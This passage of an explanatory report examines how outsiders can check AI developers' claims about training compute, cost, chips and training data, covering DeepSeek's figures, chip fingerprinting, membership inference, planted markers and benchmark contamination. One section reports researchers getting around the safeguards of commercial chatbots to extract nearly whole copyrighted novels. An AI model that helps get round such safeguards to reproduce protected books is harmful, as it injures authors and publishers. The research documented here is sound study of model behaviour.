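DeepSeek also reports that each trillion tokens took about 180,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. For 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days on the company's cluster of 2,048 chips. Dividing the operations by the chips' total running time in seconds gives an average of about 343 trillion operations a second per chip.

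Epoch AI compared this speed with a peak of 1,500 trillion operations a second for 8-bit numbers, the format in which DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic, and got a utilisation of about 23%. This is low, and Epoch AI remarked that the real mystery was why the run had been so expensive. It identified data traffic between chips as a likely reason. DeepSeek spread the experts over many chips, so the model's intermediate results had to travel to eight experts for each token in almost every layer. If all of that data had gone over the slower network between machines, just one of the several transfers needed in each layer would have taken more than 11 days in total. DeepSeek went to great lengths to reduce the delay, but plainly couldn't remove all of it.

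Five months after the original report, DeepSeek published more measurements from the same cluster, which show that Epoch AI had assumed the wrong version of the H800. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives a speed of 385 trillion operations a second and describes it as 38.94% of the chip's 16-bit peak. That peak must then be about 989 trillion, and the 8-bit peak about twice as high, which lowers Epoch AI's utilisation figure from 23% to 17%. The 343 trillion operations a second behind that figure would be 35% of the 16-bit peak, so readers need to know which peak was used to interpret a utilisation figure.

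The new measurements fit the old ones closely. Zhao and colleagues report that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days. They count about 250 billion operations per token, whereas the formula gives 222 billion because it leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in a passage. That difference of about 12% also explains the gap between 343 and 385 trillion operations a second. Half a dozen figures that stay consistent across two papers would take more care to invent than a single figure, but all of them come from DeepSeek.

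The cost figure also covers two smaller stages. DeepSeek multiplied the hours by $2, its assumed price for renting an H800 for an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

### How large a misstatement would pass

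The parameter count is the only number in the V3 calculation that outsiders can check independently, because anyone can download the model and count its parameters. Epoch AI did part of this count from the published configuration file and found 653 billion parameters in the experts that V3 switches on and off, which fits the stated total of 671 billion. The file also shows how many experts handle each token. DeepSeek is the only source for the number of tokens, the hours and the type of chip.

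The 2.664 million hours could be right even if the token count is too low. If the chips had run at 40% of the peak that Epoch AI assumed, instead of 23%, the same hours would have provided about 1.75 times as much compute, enough to train the model on 26 trillion tokens. With the corrected peak, 40% utilisation would provide 2.3 times as much compute, enough for about 34 trillion tokens. Reaching 40% might have been very hard with this kind of model, but a reader who knows only the published hours can't rule it out.

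The reported hours could also be wrong. If DeepSeek had reported 1.5 million hours for pre-training, at a cost of about $3 million, Epoch AI's method would have given a plausible 40%. A figure below about 460,000 hours would certainly have been false, because the chips could not have done the work in less time at full speed. But anything between about 1 million hours and the reported number would have been hard to challenge. DeepSeek could therefore have reported a much lower figure if it had been determined to make its training look cheap, which is a modest reason to believe the figure it gave.

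If a developer reduces the tokens and the hours it reports in the same proportion, the utilisation doesn't change. The model's abilities are then almost the only public evidence left. The Joint Research Centre suggests that regulators look for models that perform better than their declared compute would predict, and Epoch AI sometimes uses test scores in a similar way to estimate undisclosed compute. But this method can cast doubt on a figure that all the other evidence supports, as it did with V3. Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice as much compute as V3 and scored considerably lower, so some people doubted DeepSeek's figures. Epoch AI attributes the difference to technical improvements in V3's design, many of which Llama 3 lacked.

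Many developers publish too little for any comparison. OpenAI reported 2.1 million H100 hours for gpt-oss, a downloadable model with about 5 billion active parameters, but *Buy versus Build an LLM* gives no token count for it. At 30–50% of the 16-bit peak, those hours would have been enough for 75–125 trillion tokens of ordinary pre-training, far more than developers normally report. The chips may have run much less efficiently, or much of the time may have gone on reinforcement learning, but an outsider can't tell without the token count.

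### What the $5.576 million covers

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that works through problems step by step before answering. Technology shares fell sharply, and the V3 figure, usually rounded to $6 million, became widely known as the price of building a leading AI model, though DeepSeek had not claimed this. DeepSeek stated in its report that the costs cover only the "official training" of V3 and exclude earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data.

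The best-known challenge to DeepSeek's $6 million figure came from the semiconductor analysts SemiAnalysis. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost another $944 million. They believed the company had access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. They called the $6 million figure wrong and compared it to presenting one part of a product's bill of materials as the whole cost. Epoch AI examined the same run and found no evidence that DeepSeek was underreporting.

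These two conclusions are compatible. Patel and colleagues objected to treating the value of the 2.788 million GPU-hours as the cost of developing V3, but they did not dispute the number of hours. A fleet of 50,000 chips could supply that many in under two and a half days, so DeepSeek could have owned every chip that Patel and colleagues attribute to it and still have reported the final run correctly.

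| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $5.576 million | Rental value of the chips' time in V3's final training, at an assumed $2 an hour |
| About $65 million | Buying servers for 2,048 chips, at the average price implied by the estimate of Patel and colleagues |
| Over $500 million | Their minimum for the company's spending on hardware over its history |
| About $1.6 billion | Their estimate for all the servers, which DeepSeek shares with the hedge fund High-Flyer |
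| $944 million | Their estimate for operating those servers |

None of these amounts is the cost of developing V3. The $1.6 billion includes chips that High-Flyer used for trading and chips used to answer customers' questions. The $5.576 million leaves out staff, data, every experiment before the final run, and the teacher model, a version of R1 that DeepSeek used to teach V3 some of its reasoning. A fair total would require a record of which jobs on the shared chips belonged to V3, and DeepSeek hasn't published one. The evidence for the larger estimates is also mostly private. Patel and colleagues refer to their own model of the chip market, which they sell to clients, and introduce several of their numbers with "we believe".

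Even the narrow figure depends heavily on the assumed price. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently estimates 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours for V3, close to what DeepSeek reported. But it puts the cost at only $2.9 million because it assumes less than $1.20 per GPU-hour.

Other developers' headline costs can cover even less of the training. The Chinese company MiniMax reported a cost of $0.53 million for its M1 model, which *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists as the cost of the reinforcement learning stage alone. That stage's 258,048 GPU-hours equal exactly 512 chips running for three weeks. M1 was also further pre-trained on 7.5 trillion tokens, with 46 billion active parameters. If MiniMax's chips ran as fast as DeepSeek's, this pre-training would have cost over $3 million at $2 per GPU-hour, about six times the published amount.

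A similar argument followed the release of Kimi K2 Thinking by Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, in November 2025. CNBC, citing an unnamed source, reported that the model had cost $4.6 million to train. Moonshot's founders replied on Reddit that this was not an official number, and that the cost was hard to quantify because so much of it was research and experiments. The figure was at least plausible for a final run. Moonshot had stated that the underlying K2 model has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which would cost about $4.8 million at DeepSeek's speed and price. But this does little to confirm the unnamed source's figure, since anyone could have produced it with the same calculation.

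### An outside estimate meets a later disclosure

The first version of DeepSeek's R1 paper, published in January 2025, gave no cost or compute figures for turning V3 into R1. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had left them out to avoid revealing how many chips it had. Epoch AI tried to calculate them from other details in the paper.

Most of the training was reinforcement learning, where the compute depends on the number of answers the model writes, their average length and the number of active parameters. Epoch AI used eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, because V3 does an unusual amount of arithmetic when it writes text. It read the number of rounds of adjustment (8,000) and the average answer length (4,000 tokens) from graphs in the paper. The paper did not give the number of answers in each round, so Epoch AI used the figure from an earlier DeepSeek project,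 which had 1,024 questions with 64 answers each.

This came to 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about $1 million if the chips worked as efficiently as in pre-training. Epoch AI warned that the borrowed number was the largest source of uncertainty. A second round of reinforcement learning might have doubled the cost and smaller batches might have halved it, so Epoch AI kept $1 million as its estimate for the whole step from V3 to R1.

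DeepSeek published its own figure in September 2025, in the supplement to a paper in the journal *Nature* by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. It was the first cost estimate for R1 that the company had released, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. An updated version of the original paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), has the same breakdown:

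| Work | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero, a preliminary model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

So the $294,000 is a real disclosure, but it covers only the work after V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* says this is on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. The $294,000 also leaves out trials on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model, for which DeepSeek used older A100 chips. The two reinforcement learning stages each ran on 512 H800s, for about 198 and 80 hours, and multiplying the number of chips by the hours gives the GPU-hours in the table.

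Epoch AI's $1 million estimate covered the same work, so it was about 3.4 times too high if DeepSeek's figure is right. It would have been much further off if two larger errors had not partly cancelled out. Epoch AI had assumed that R1-Zero's training took 8,000 rounds of 65,536 answers each. Guo and colleagues report that each round used 512 answers, so even with 10,400 rounds, DeepSeek generated only about a hundredth as many answers as Epoch AI had assumed. But the chips also ran far less efficiently than Epoch AI had assumed. If the answers averaged 4,000 tokens, each chip did only about 17 trillion useful operations a second, a twentieth of its speed in pre-training, whereas Epoch AI had considered even a fivefold drop unrealistic.

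Such a low speed is believable for this kind of training. R1-Zero wrote 8,192 answers at a time, and an answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long, or twice that near the end. Epoch AI put the writing speed of DeepSeek's public service at about 50 tokens a second. At that speed, a 32,768-token answer takes 11 minutes. If every batch had to wait for one answer of that length, writing those answers would take about 140 of the 198 hours, and many chips would be idle for much of the time. This supports the published duration, but the hours are still DeepSeek's own figure, even though referees approved the paper.

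The disclosure also weakens the suspicion that DeepSeek was hiding chips. A job on 512 H800s would have fitted easily into the cluster of 2,048 that the company had already described, so the compute figure it left out in January would not have revealed a much larger fleet.

### An estimate that was 88 times too high

Outsiders have made much larger mistakes. In 2019 Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum published *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, one of the first papers to estimate the carbon emissions from training language models. Its most quoted estimate was for the Evolved Transformer, a network design that Google researchers found through an architecture search, in which a program trains many candidate designs and keeps the best. Strubell and her colleagues estimated that the search emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about as much as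 five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel.

In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), David Patterson and colleagues put the true figure at 3.2 tonnes, so the original estimate was 88 times too high. The largest error was in the amount of computation. Strubell and her colleagues had multiplied the total number of training steps in the search by the time a step takes for the full-size model. But Google had run the search on small stand-in models to save money and had enlarged only the winning designs, so this calculation made the estimate about 19 times too high. The remaining factor of nearly five arose because Strubell and her colleagues had assumed ordinary Nvidia chips and average American data centres, whereas Google had used its own, more efficient ones.

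The multiplication and the published number of steps were both correct. The problem, as with Epoch AI's estimate for R1, was that the outsiders lacked a fact about what happened in each step and filled it in with a reasonable guess. The 284-tonne estimate had circulated for two years when Patterson's paper appeared.

The people who corrected the 284-tonne estimate included all three designers of the Evolved Transformer, who knew how the search had worked. Their figure of 3.2 tonnes therefore also comes from the developer. It deserves more trust than the earlier estimate because they based it on the machines Google used and identified the specific mistake, but an outsider could repeat only part of their calculation.

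### Disputes about which chips a developer used

Calculation helps even less when the dispute is about the type of chip. Patel and colleagues note that the H800 has the same computing power as the H100 but a different connection speed. If DeepSeek had secretly trained V3 on H100s, the peak speed in the formula would have been the same, and the published hours would have looked just as plausible. The type of chip still matters legally, because US export controls barred sales of the H100 to China from 2022 and of the H800 from 2023.

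Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H100s as well as 10,000 H800s. US officials also suspected it of holding H100s that it was not allowed to have, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. The evidence on DeepSeek's side was its own papers, which mention only H800s and A100s, and a statement from Nvidia that it had delivered the H800s before the restrictions took effect. A supplier's statement is better evidence than the developer's alone, even though Nvidia had an interest in showing that it had followed the rules. Nvidia's statement shows that DeepSeek obtained H800s lawfully, but not that it had no other chips.

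By 2026 the argument had moved on to Hopper's successor, Blackwell, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to Chinese companies. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that American officials were worried about purchases through overseas subsidiaries. In July Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made accusations against Moonshot over its new model, Kimi K3. He wrote on X that the company had acquired servers with GB300s, a type of Blackwell chip, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also accused it of distilling an American model. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Kratsios may have had access to intelligence, but he published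 no documents to support the accusation, and he did not say for certain that Moonshot used the chips for training.

In November, Unemployment Labs published technical evidence in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training starts, a program fills the model with random numbers, and their pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Faint traces of this pattern remain in the finished weights. The investigators recovered these traces from models that anyone can download, then searched for the combination of starting settings and chip layout that would reproduce them. The patterns in Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro match Nvidia's GB200 or GB300, which have 152 cores. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matches the B200 or B300, which have 148. DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's earlier K2 match Hopper chips, which their developers had said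 they used.

The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware. Chance is also very unlikely to explain the results for the suspect models. In a search of some 6 trillion combinations, the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above random variation, but the strongest evidence for each suspect model was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. Specially configured AMD chips could produce the same pattern, but they are restricted too, and Unemployment Labs ruled them out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considered them very unlikely for the others. The method can't distinguish an H800 from an H100, so it doesn't settle the older dispute about V3.

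The pattern identifies only the chip that created the starting numbers. A developer could create them on one machine and train the model on others, though it would have little reason to. To estimate how many chips the training used, Unemployment Labs divided the operation count by the speed of a Blackwell chip at 35% utilisation and assumed a run of two to three months. Its best estimate for Kimi K3 is 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips, with a full range of 1,000 to 8,000. The same arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, and DeepSeek had reported 2,048.

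The findings support the part of Kratsios's accusation about the kind of chip. They provide no evidence about Thailand, because the weights don't show where a chip was or who owned it. Unemployment Labs therefore draws no conclusion about whether anyone broke the export rules.

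## Testing data claims on the finished model

The weights also hold traces of the text a developer trained on, though these are usually much fainter than the traces of its chips. Anyone who can query the model can look for these traces without the developer's help, which is useful to authors and publishers who doubt a statement about training data. Membership inference tests whether a model predicts one text suspiciously well. Dataset inference combines many such measurements into a single test of a whole collection. Extraction means trying to make the model reproduce long passages word for word.

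Extraction needs only the model's answers. The other two methods generally need the probability that the model gives to each token. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for a downloadable model, but many commercial services withhold them.

### Membership inference

Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book. The basic test has four steps:

1. Run a passage through the model and record the probability it gives, at each point, to the token that actually comes next.
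2. Convert these probabilities into a loss, the average of their negative logarithms. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and one of 10% gives 2.3, so a low loss means that the model predicted the passage well.
3. Calculate the loss on comparable passages that the developer cannot have used.
4. Choose a threshold that few of those unseen passages fall below, and flag the disputed passage if its loss is lower.

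The comparison in the third step is essential because almost any model predicts a standard software licence well. Researchers have also tried to correct for how predictable a text is in itself. They divide the loss by the size of the text after compression, count only the least likely tokens, compare the text with slightly reworded copies, or subtract the loss of a second model, called a reference model.

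The false positive rate is the share of texts outside the training data that a test wrongly flags. Even a low rate can produce mostly false accusations if few of the candidates were in the data. Take a test that is right 90% of the time, both for texts in the training data and for texts outside it, and apply it to 10,000 documents:

| Documents that were in the data | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
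|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 998 | 1.8% |
| 500 | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |

Someone who runs the test on everything they ever posted online may be in the first row's situation, where more than 98 of every 100 flags are wrong. A novelist whose book is in a pirated collection that the developer admits downloading is closer to the last row, but most of her evidence then comes from the admission rather than the test. If the false positive rate fell to 1% and the test still flagged 90% of the texts that were in the training data, the share of correct flags in the first row would rise to only 15%.

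### How well the tests work on language models

Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. A coin toss has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test has 1. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tried five tests on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained it on a public collection called the Pile but held out a separate portion, so the researchers knew which texts had been used in training. No test reached an AUC of 0.6 on any kind of text except code from GitHub, where the best reached 0.72.

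Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. Developers usually train on each text only about once, among an enormous number of others, so any one text has little effect on the model. Texts inside and outside the training data also overlap heavily. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in the unused Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data, and for GitHub the share was over three quarters.

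Earlier papers had reported much better results, but many had compared old articles that were in the training data with new ones that could not have been. Such a test can succeed just by recognising an article's age. When Duan and colleagues used Wikipedia articles from after August 2023 as the unseen texts, the best AUC for the largest model rose from 0.58 to 0.80. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) replaced the old articles with others from the same period that were not in the training data, and a leading test still labelled them as training texts with an AUC of 0.7. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one popular benchmark of this kind, a simple word-counting program with no access to the model identified 94.7% of the old articles at a false positive rate of 5%.

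Wang and colleagues built a fairer benchmark from Pythia's checkpoints. Pythia's developers shuffled the training data and published the order, so texts used shortly before a checkpoint come from the same mixture as texts used after it. Word-counting programs could not distinguish the two groups, and neither could any of six published tests run on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. With 1,000 texts in each group, the experiment could have missed a very weak signal, but a signal that weak could not support an accusation.

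Methods that use more compute do better. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 reference models, each on a random half of a pool of texts. About half of the reference models had trained on any disputed text, so the researchers could see what loss to expect with and without it. They used 128 reference models to test each target model. Even so, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model trained in the normal way, with one pass through the data, and it was only 0.55 for the largest, which had a billion parameters. The test worked better when training data was repeated. When they trained a small model with two passes through half as much text, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

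Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a randomized experiment on OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data, code and checkpoints. They put together 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair. Then they re-ran a late stage of pre-training, 50 billion tokens long, with the chosen documents inserted. Their reference model, which was better than any a real investigator would have, came from the institute's own run, which used the same data in the same order apart from those insertions.

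When documents were new to the model and inserted once, training improved the model's prediction of the inserted document more than its prediction of the partner document in 85% of pairs. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the main test caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents. If 5% of the candidates had been in the training data, only 17% of the documents it flagged would have been correctly identified. If 0.2% had been, the figure would have been below 1%. An improved score with a separate threshold for each kind of text caught 31% of the inserted documents, but only 12.5% of the scientific papers. Tests without a reference model never caught more than 1.6%.

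A document that appears many times in the training data is much easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues detected 79% of the scientific papers they had inserted eight times. That figure is rough because it comes from only about 100 pairs, but it suggests that this kind of test works far better on a widely copied news story than on a private blog post.

### Why the error rate is unknown for a commercial model

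In all these experiments the researchers knew what was in the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that better tests cannot make up for not knowing this about a commercial model.

If a newspaper accuses a developer of training on an article, the relevant false positive rate is how often the test would have flagged the article if the developer had trained the same model without it. Measuring that rate would require training the model many times without the article, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money. They instead measure how often the test flags other texts that the developer certainly did not use.

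Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which this substitute fails completely. Suppose half of the models trained without the article would still predict it well, because of randomness in training, but all of them would predict the other texts badly. The measured false positive rate would be zero, while the true rate would be 50%. The example is artificial, but an investigator with only one model to examine can't rule out something similar.

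Suitable comparison texts are also hard to find. Articles from after the model's cutoff date differ from earlier ones in subject and vocabulary. Articles from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but the developer may have copied the newspaper's site a year earlier, so that neither group was in the data. Maini and colleagues suggest using an author's unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues reply that drafts are less polished than the final version, and that publication changes what people write elsewhere on the internet. They imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on encyclopaedia pages and fan sites about Harry Potter, but never on the novels, would still predict the Harry Potter version better than an otherwise identical draft about Leo Osborne.

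Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flag examples that closely resemble a training example but were not in the training data. An accused developer could exploit this weakness in court by running the investigator's own test on such examples and showing the judge the false alarms.

These objections rule out membership inference as proof on its own, but it could still help an investigator decide which documents to ask about. The objections are also weaker when a developer has published its full training recipe. Banaei and colleagues tested a reference model that differed from the institute's run only in the random order of the data, and it kept 92% of the ideal reference's advantage over chance. But a developer that publishes enough for others to repeat the training has normally published the data too,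 so the test is rarely needed in such cases.

### Pooling many documents

An author usually has many pages, and a publisher many articles. If training on these texts makes them slightly more predictable to the model on average, a test of the whole collection can detect that training even when a test of any single document fails, because random variation partly cancels out across documents.

In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, training improved the prediction of a chosen document, relative to its partner, by an average of 0.71 standard deviations. The average over *n* pairs is therefore about 0.71 × √*n* standard errors above zero. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a 5% false positive rate, that average must be about 2.5 standard errors above zero, which takes 13 pairs. The effect shrank to 0.27 standard deviations, and the test needed 87 pairs, when the experiment used a weaker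 reference model, the published checkpoint from which this stage of training began.

Maini and colleagues developed a version of dataset inference that needs no retrained reference model. An author supplies published texts that the developer may have used and similar private texts that it cannot have used. The investigator calculates 52 membership scores for each text, then uses half of the texts to learn which combination of scores best separates the two groups. The investigator then applies that combination to the other half and uses a standard statistical test to check whether the published and private texts have different average scores.

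On the largest Pythia model, this method correctly identified the training data for all 20 parts of the Pile, using 1,000 training texts and 1,000 unused texts for each part. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough. When Maini and colleagues compared two sets of unused texts, they got no false alarms. Their threshold was lenient, since it would allow one false alarm in ten by chance, but many of the correct results were far stronger than it required. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) likewise concluded that membership inference works on large models only when the investigator combines evidence from several documents.

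Pooling removes random variation, but it makes a systematic difference between the groups look more convincing. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, most of the inserted text came from scientific papers, which made the model better at predicting other scientific papers too. This general improvement was larger than the extra effect of training on a particular paper. When the researchers compared 13 unused papers with unused posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Maini and colleagues avoided this problem by taking both halves of each comparison from the same shuffled collection. A publisher that compares its published texts with rejected drafts can't be sure that the two groups are similar enough.

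The method of Maini and colleagues also requires token probabilities, which testers can't always get. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) proposes a version for models that return only text, but this version doesn't work if the developer trained on less than half of the suspect samples.

### Planting marker texts

A publisher can get a valid false positive rate by planting a marker in its pages before the developer collects them. It first draws up a list of, say, 1,000 random strings of characters, then picks one at random and hides it in the code of its web pages, where a crawler will copy it but readers won't see it. After the model's release, the publisher calculates the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them. If the developer didn't train on the pages, the published string is no more likely than any other to come near the top. For a list of *N* strings, Zhang and colleagues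 show that:

false positive rate ≤ *k* / *N*

where *k* is the lowest rank that the publisher will accept as evidence. If it accepts a place in the top 10 out of 1,000, the rate is at most 1%. The publisher doesn't need to know anything about how the developer trained the model, because the only chance event in the calculation is its own draw.

The formula fails if people notice the string and repeat it elsewhere, or if the publisher chooses the string after seeing the ranking. The publisher could address suspicion of the second problem by depositing the list and its choice with a third party beforehand. The model must also learn the string well enough for it to stand out, so it helps to put the string on many pages. But a developer that removes duplicates or meaningless text may delete it, so failing to find the string is only weak evidence that the developer didn't use those pages.

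A watermark spreads the marker through ordinary prose. The publisher uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and slightly favours words from one of them. A model trained on enough of this text tends to favour the same words. Zhang and colleagues report detecting this preference when as little as 5% of the training text carried the watermark. One publisher's text may make up that much of a small fine-tuning set, but very few publishers could supply 5% of a pre-training set.

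Planted texts work well for checking a developer's claim that it excludes websites that refuse permission. But a positive result shows only that text from the page reached the training data. The developer's crawler may have obeyed the refusal, and the text may have come from someone else's copy of the page in a public dataset.

### Reproducing whole books

Extraction avoids most of the statistical difficulty because a model is extremely unlikely to produce a long, distinctive passage by accident. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If a model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", that isn't evidence that it was trained on a particular text. Several sentences from the middle of a novel have so many plausible alternatives that the rate is practically zero, provided the prompt didn't contain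 them. The calculation crudely treats all the alternatives as equally likely, but the estimated rate is so low that even a large error would leave it very small.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of 200 books they could recover from 14 downloadable models. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%. For comparison, a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would complete all 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

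Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised a few books almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. It produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book from the opening words alone. All 200 books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several AI developers are known to have used, so the training data probably included many of the books from which no passages could be recovered.

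Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025, mainly with books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised. For the first Harry Potter novel, the most successful runs recovered these shares of the text, counting only long and nearly exact passages:

| Model | Developer | Share of the book recovered |
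|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 4.0% |

Ahmed and colleagues had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, while the other two models complied directly. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4% may reflect a better safeguard rather than less memorization. Settings also differed between the models, and the researchers warn against using the figures to rank the models. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered no more than 10% of the text.

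Claimants have tried to use extraction in lawsuits. Extracting a nearly complete novel is about as good as evidence from a finished model gets. It shows that the developer trained on the words, but not which copy it used or whether it paid for that copy. A famous paragraph is weaker evidence because it may have come from reviews and quotation sites. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how easily they could detect, through membership inference, that it was in the training data, so a failure of one test doesn't predict a failure of the other.

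### Claims that a text was not used

If a developer says "we did not train on this book", a test that finds no trace of the book is only weak support for the claim. The main test in Banaei and colleagues' experiment catches 3.8% of documents that were in the training data and wrongly flags 1% of those that were not. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a document was in the training data. If a test with these error rates does not flag the document, that chance falls only to 49.3%.

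A negative result for a whole collection can be stronger evidence. If the pooled test has an 80% chance of detecting the collection and a 5% false positive rate, a negative result lowers the probability that the model was trained on the collection from 50% to about 17%. But those error rates assume well-matched comparison texts and a good reference model, which someone checking a commercial model seldom has. The result would also apply only to the collection tested, while a developer's promise might cover all pirated books.

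The traces that documents leave in a model also fade during training. Documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted early in a training stage kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end of that stage. The usual later steps, such as fine-tuning, removed much less, leaving 89% of the average effect.

A developer could try to hide a source by changing the text before training on it. Duan and colleagues replaced a few words in training texts with random ones, and the tests then almost always treated the texts as unseen. An innocent change of format can also weaken the result. Banaei and colleagues trained on the source files of scientific papers, and the effect was only about a third as large when they tested with text from the PDF versions. Rewriting also makes it unclear what counts as training on a text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*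 (2026) points out that a paraphrase may keep sensitive information without matching the original wording, so a developer that trained only on paraphrases of a book could say that it never trained on the book.

The same problem affects scientific credit. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, observes that outsiders can't search most commercial training data to check whether a result presented as new was already there, perhaps in different terms or another language. This doesn't affect whether a proof is correct. Specialists would probably know of an earlier solution to a famous open problem, so the uncertainty is greatest for obscure results. To confirm that a result was absent, a checker needs access to the data or a reliable record of what the model was trained on.

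### Test questions in the training data

Developers advertise their models with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A model may score well by recalling questions and answers that were in its training data, which is called contamination. This often happens by accident, when developers crawl websites where people have posted benchmark questions. A developer's statement that it removed the test questions is another claim of absence, and the transparency index found that no company adequately reports the overlap between its training data and the benchmarks.

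Outsiders can sometimes prove that a model was trained on a benchmark, using the same logic as a planted text. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) relies on the fact that many benchmark files list their questions in an arbitrary order. A model trained without the file would therefore have only a 1% chance of giving the published order a higher probability than each of 99 random shufflings. The test would miss contamination if the developer shuffled the questions before training.

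Keeping the questions secret prevents accidental contamination, but whoever holds them must be trustworthy. FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI created with funding from OpenAI. The public learned of OpenAI's role in December 2024, when the company announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was funding the benchmark.

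In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and their solutions. He said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use them for training. Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. The score of 25% is mild evidence that it didn't, since a model trained intensively on the solutions would probably have solved far more of the problems, but it doesn't rule out that OpenAI used some of them in training.

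The released version of o3 solved only about 10% of the problems when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. The lower score doesn't show cheating either, because the released model differed from the one in the announcement, OpenAI may have let the earlier version use much more computing power per problem, and the two tests used different sets of problems.

Keeping the problems secret makes one test unusually informative. If a model recited an unpublished problem along with Epoch AI's solution, its developer could hardly claim that the text was collected from the web by accident. Epoch AI also arranged for OpenAI not to receive the solutions to about 50 problems. If a model did much better on the other problems than on these, and both groups were equally difficult, that would suggest it was trained on the other problems' solutions.

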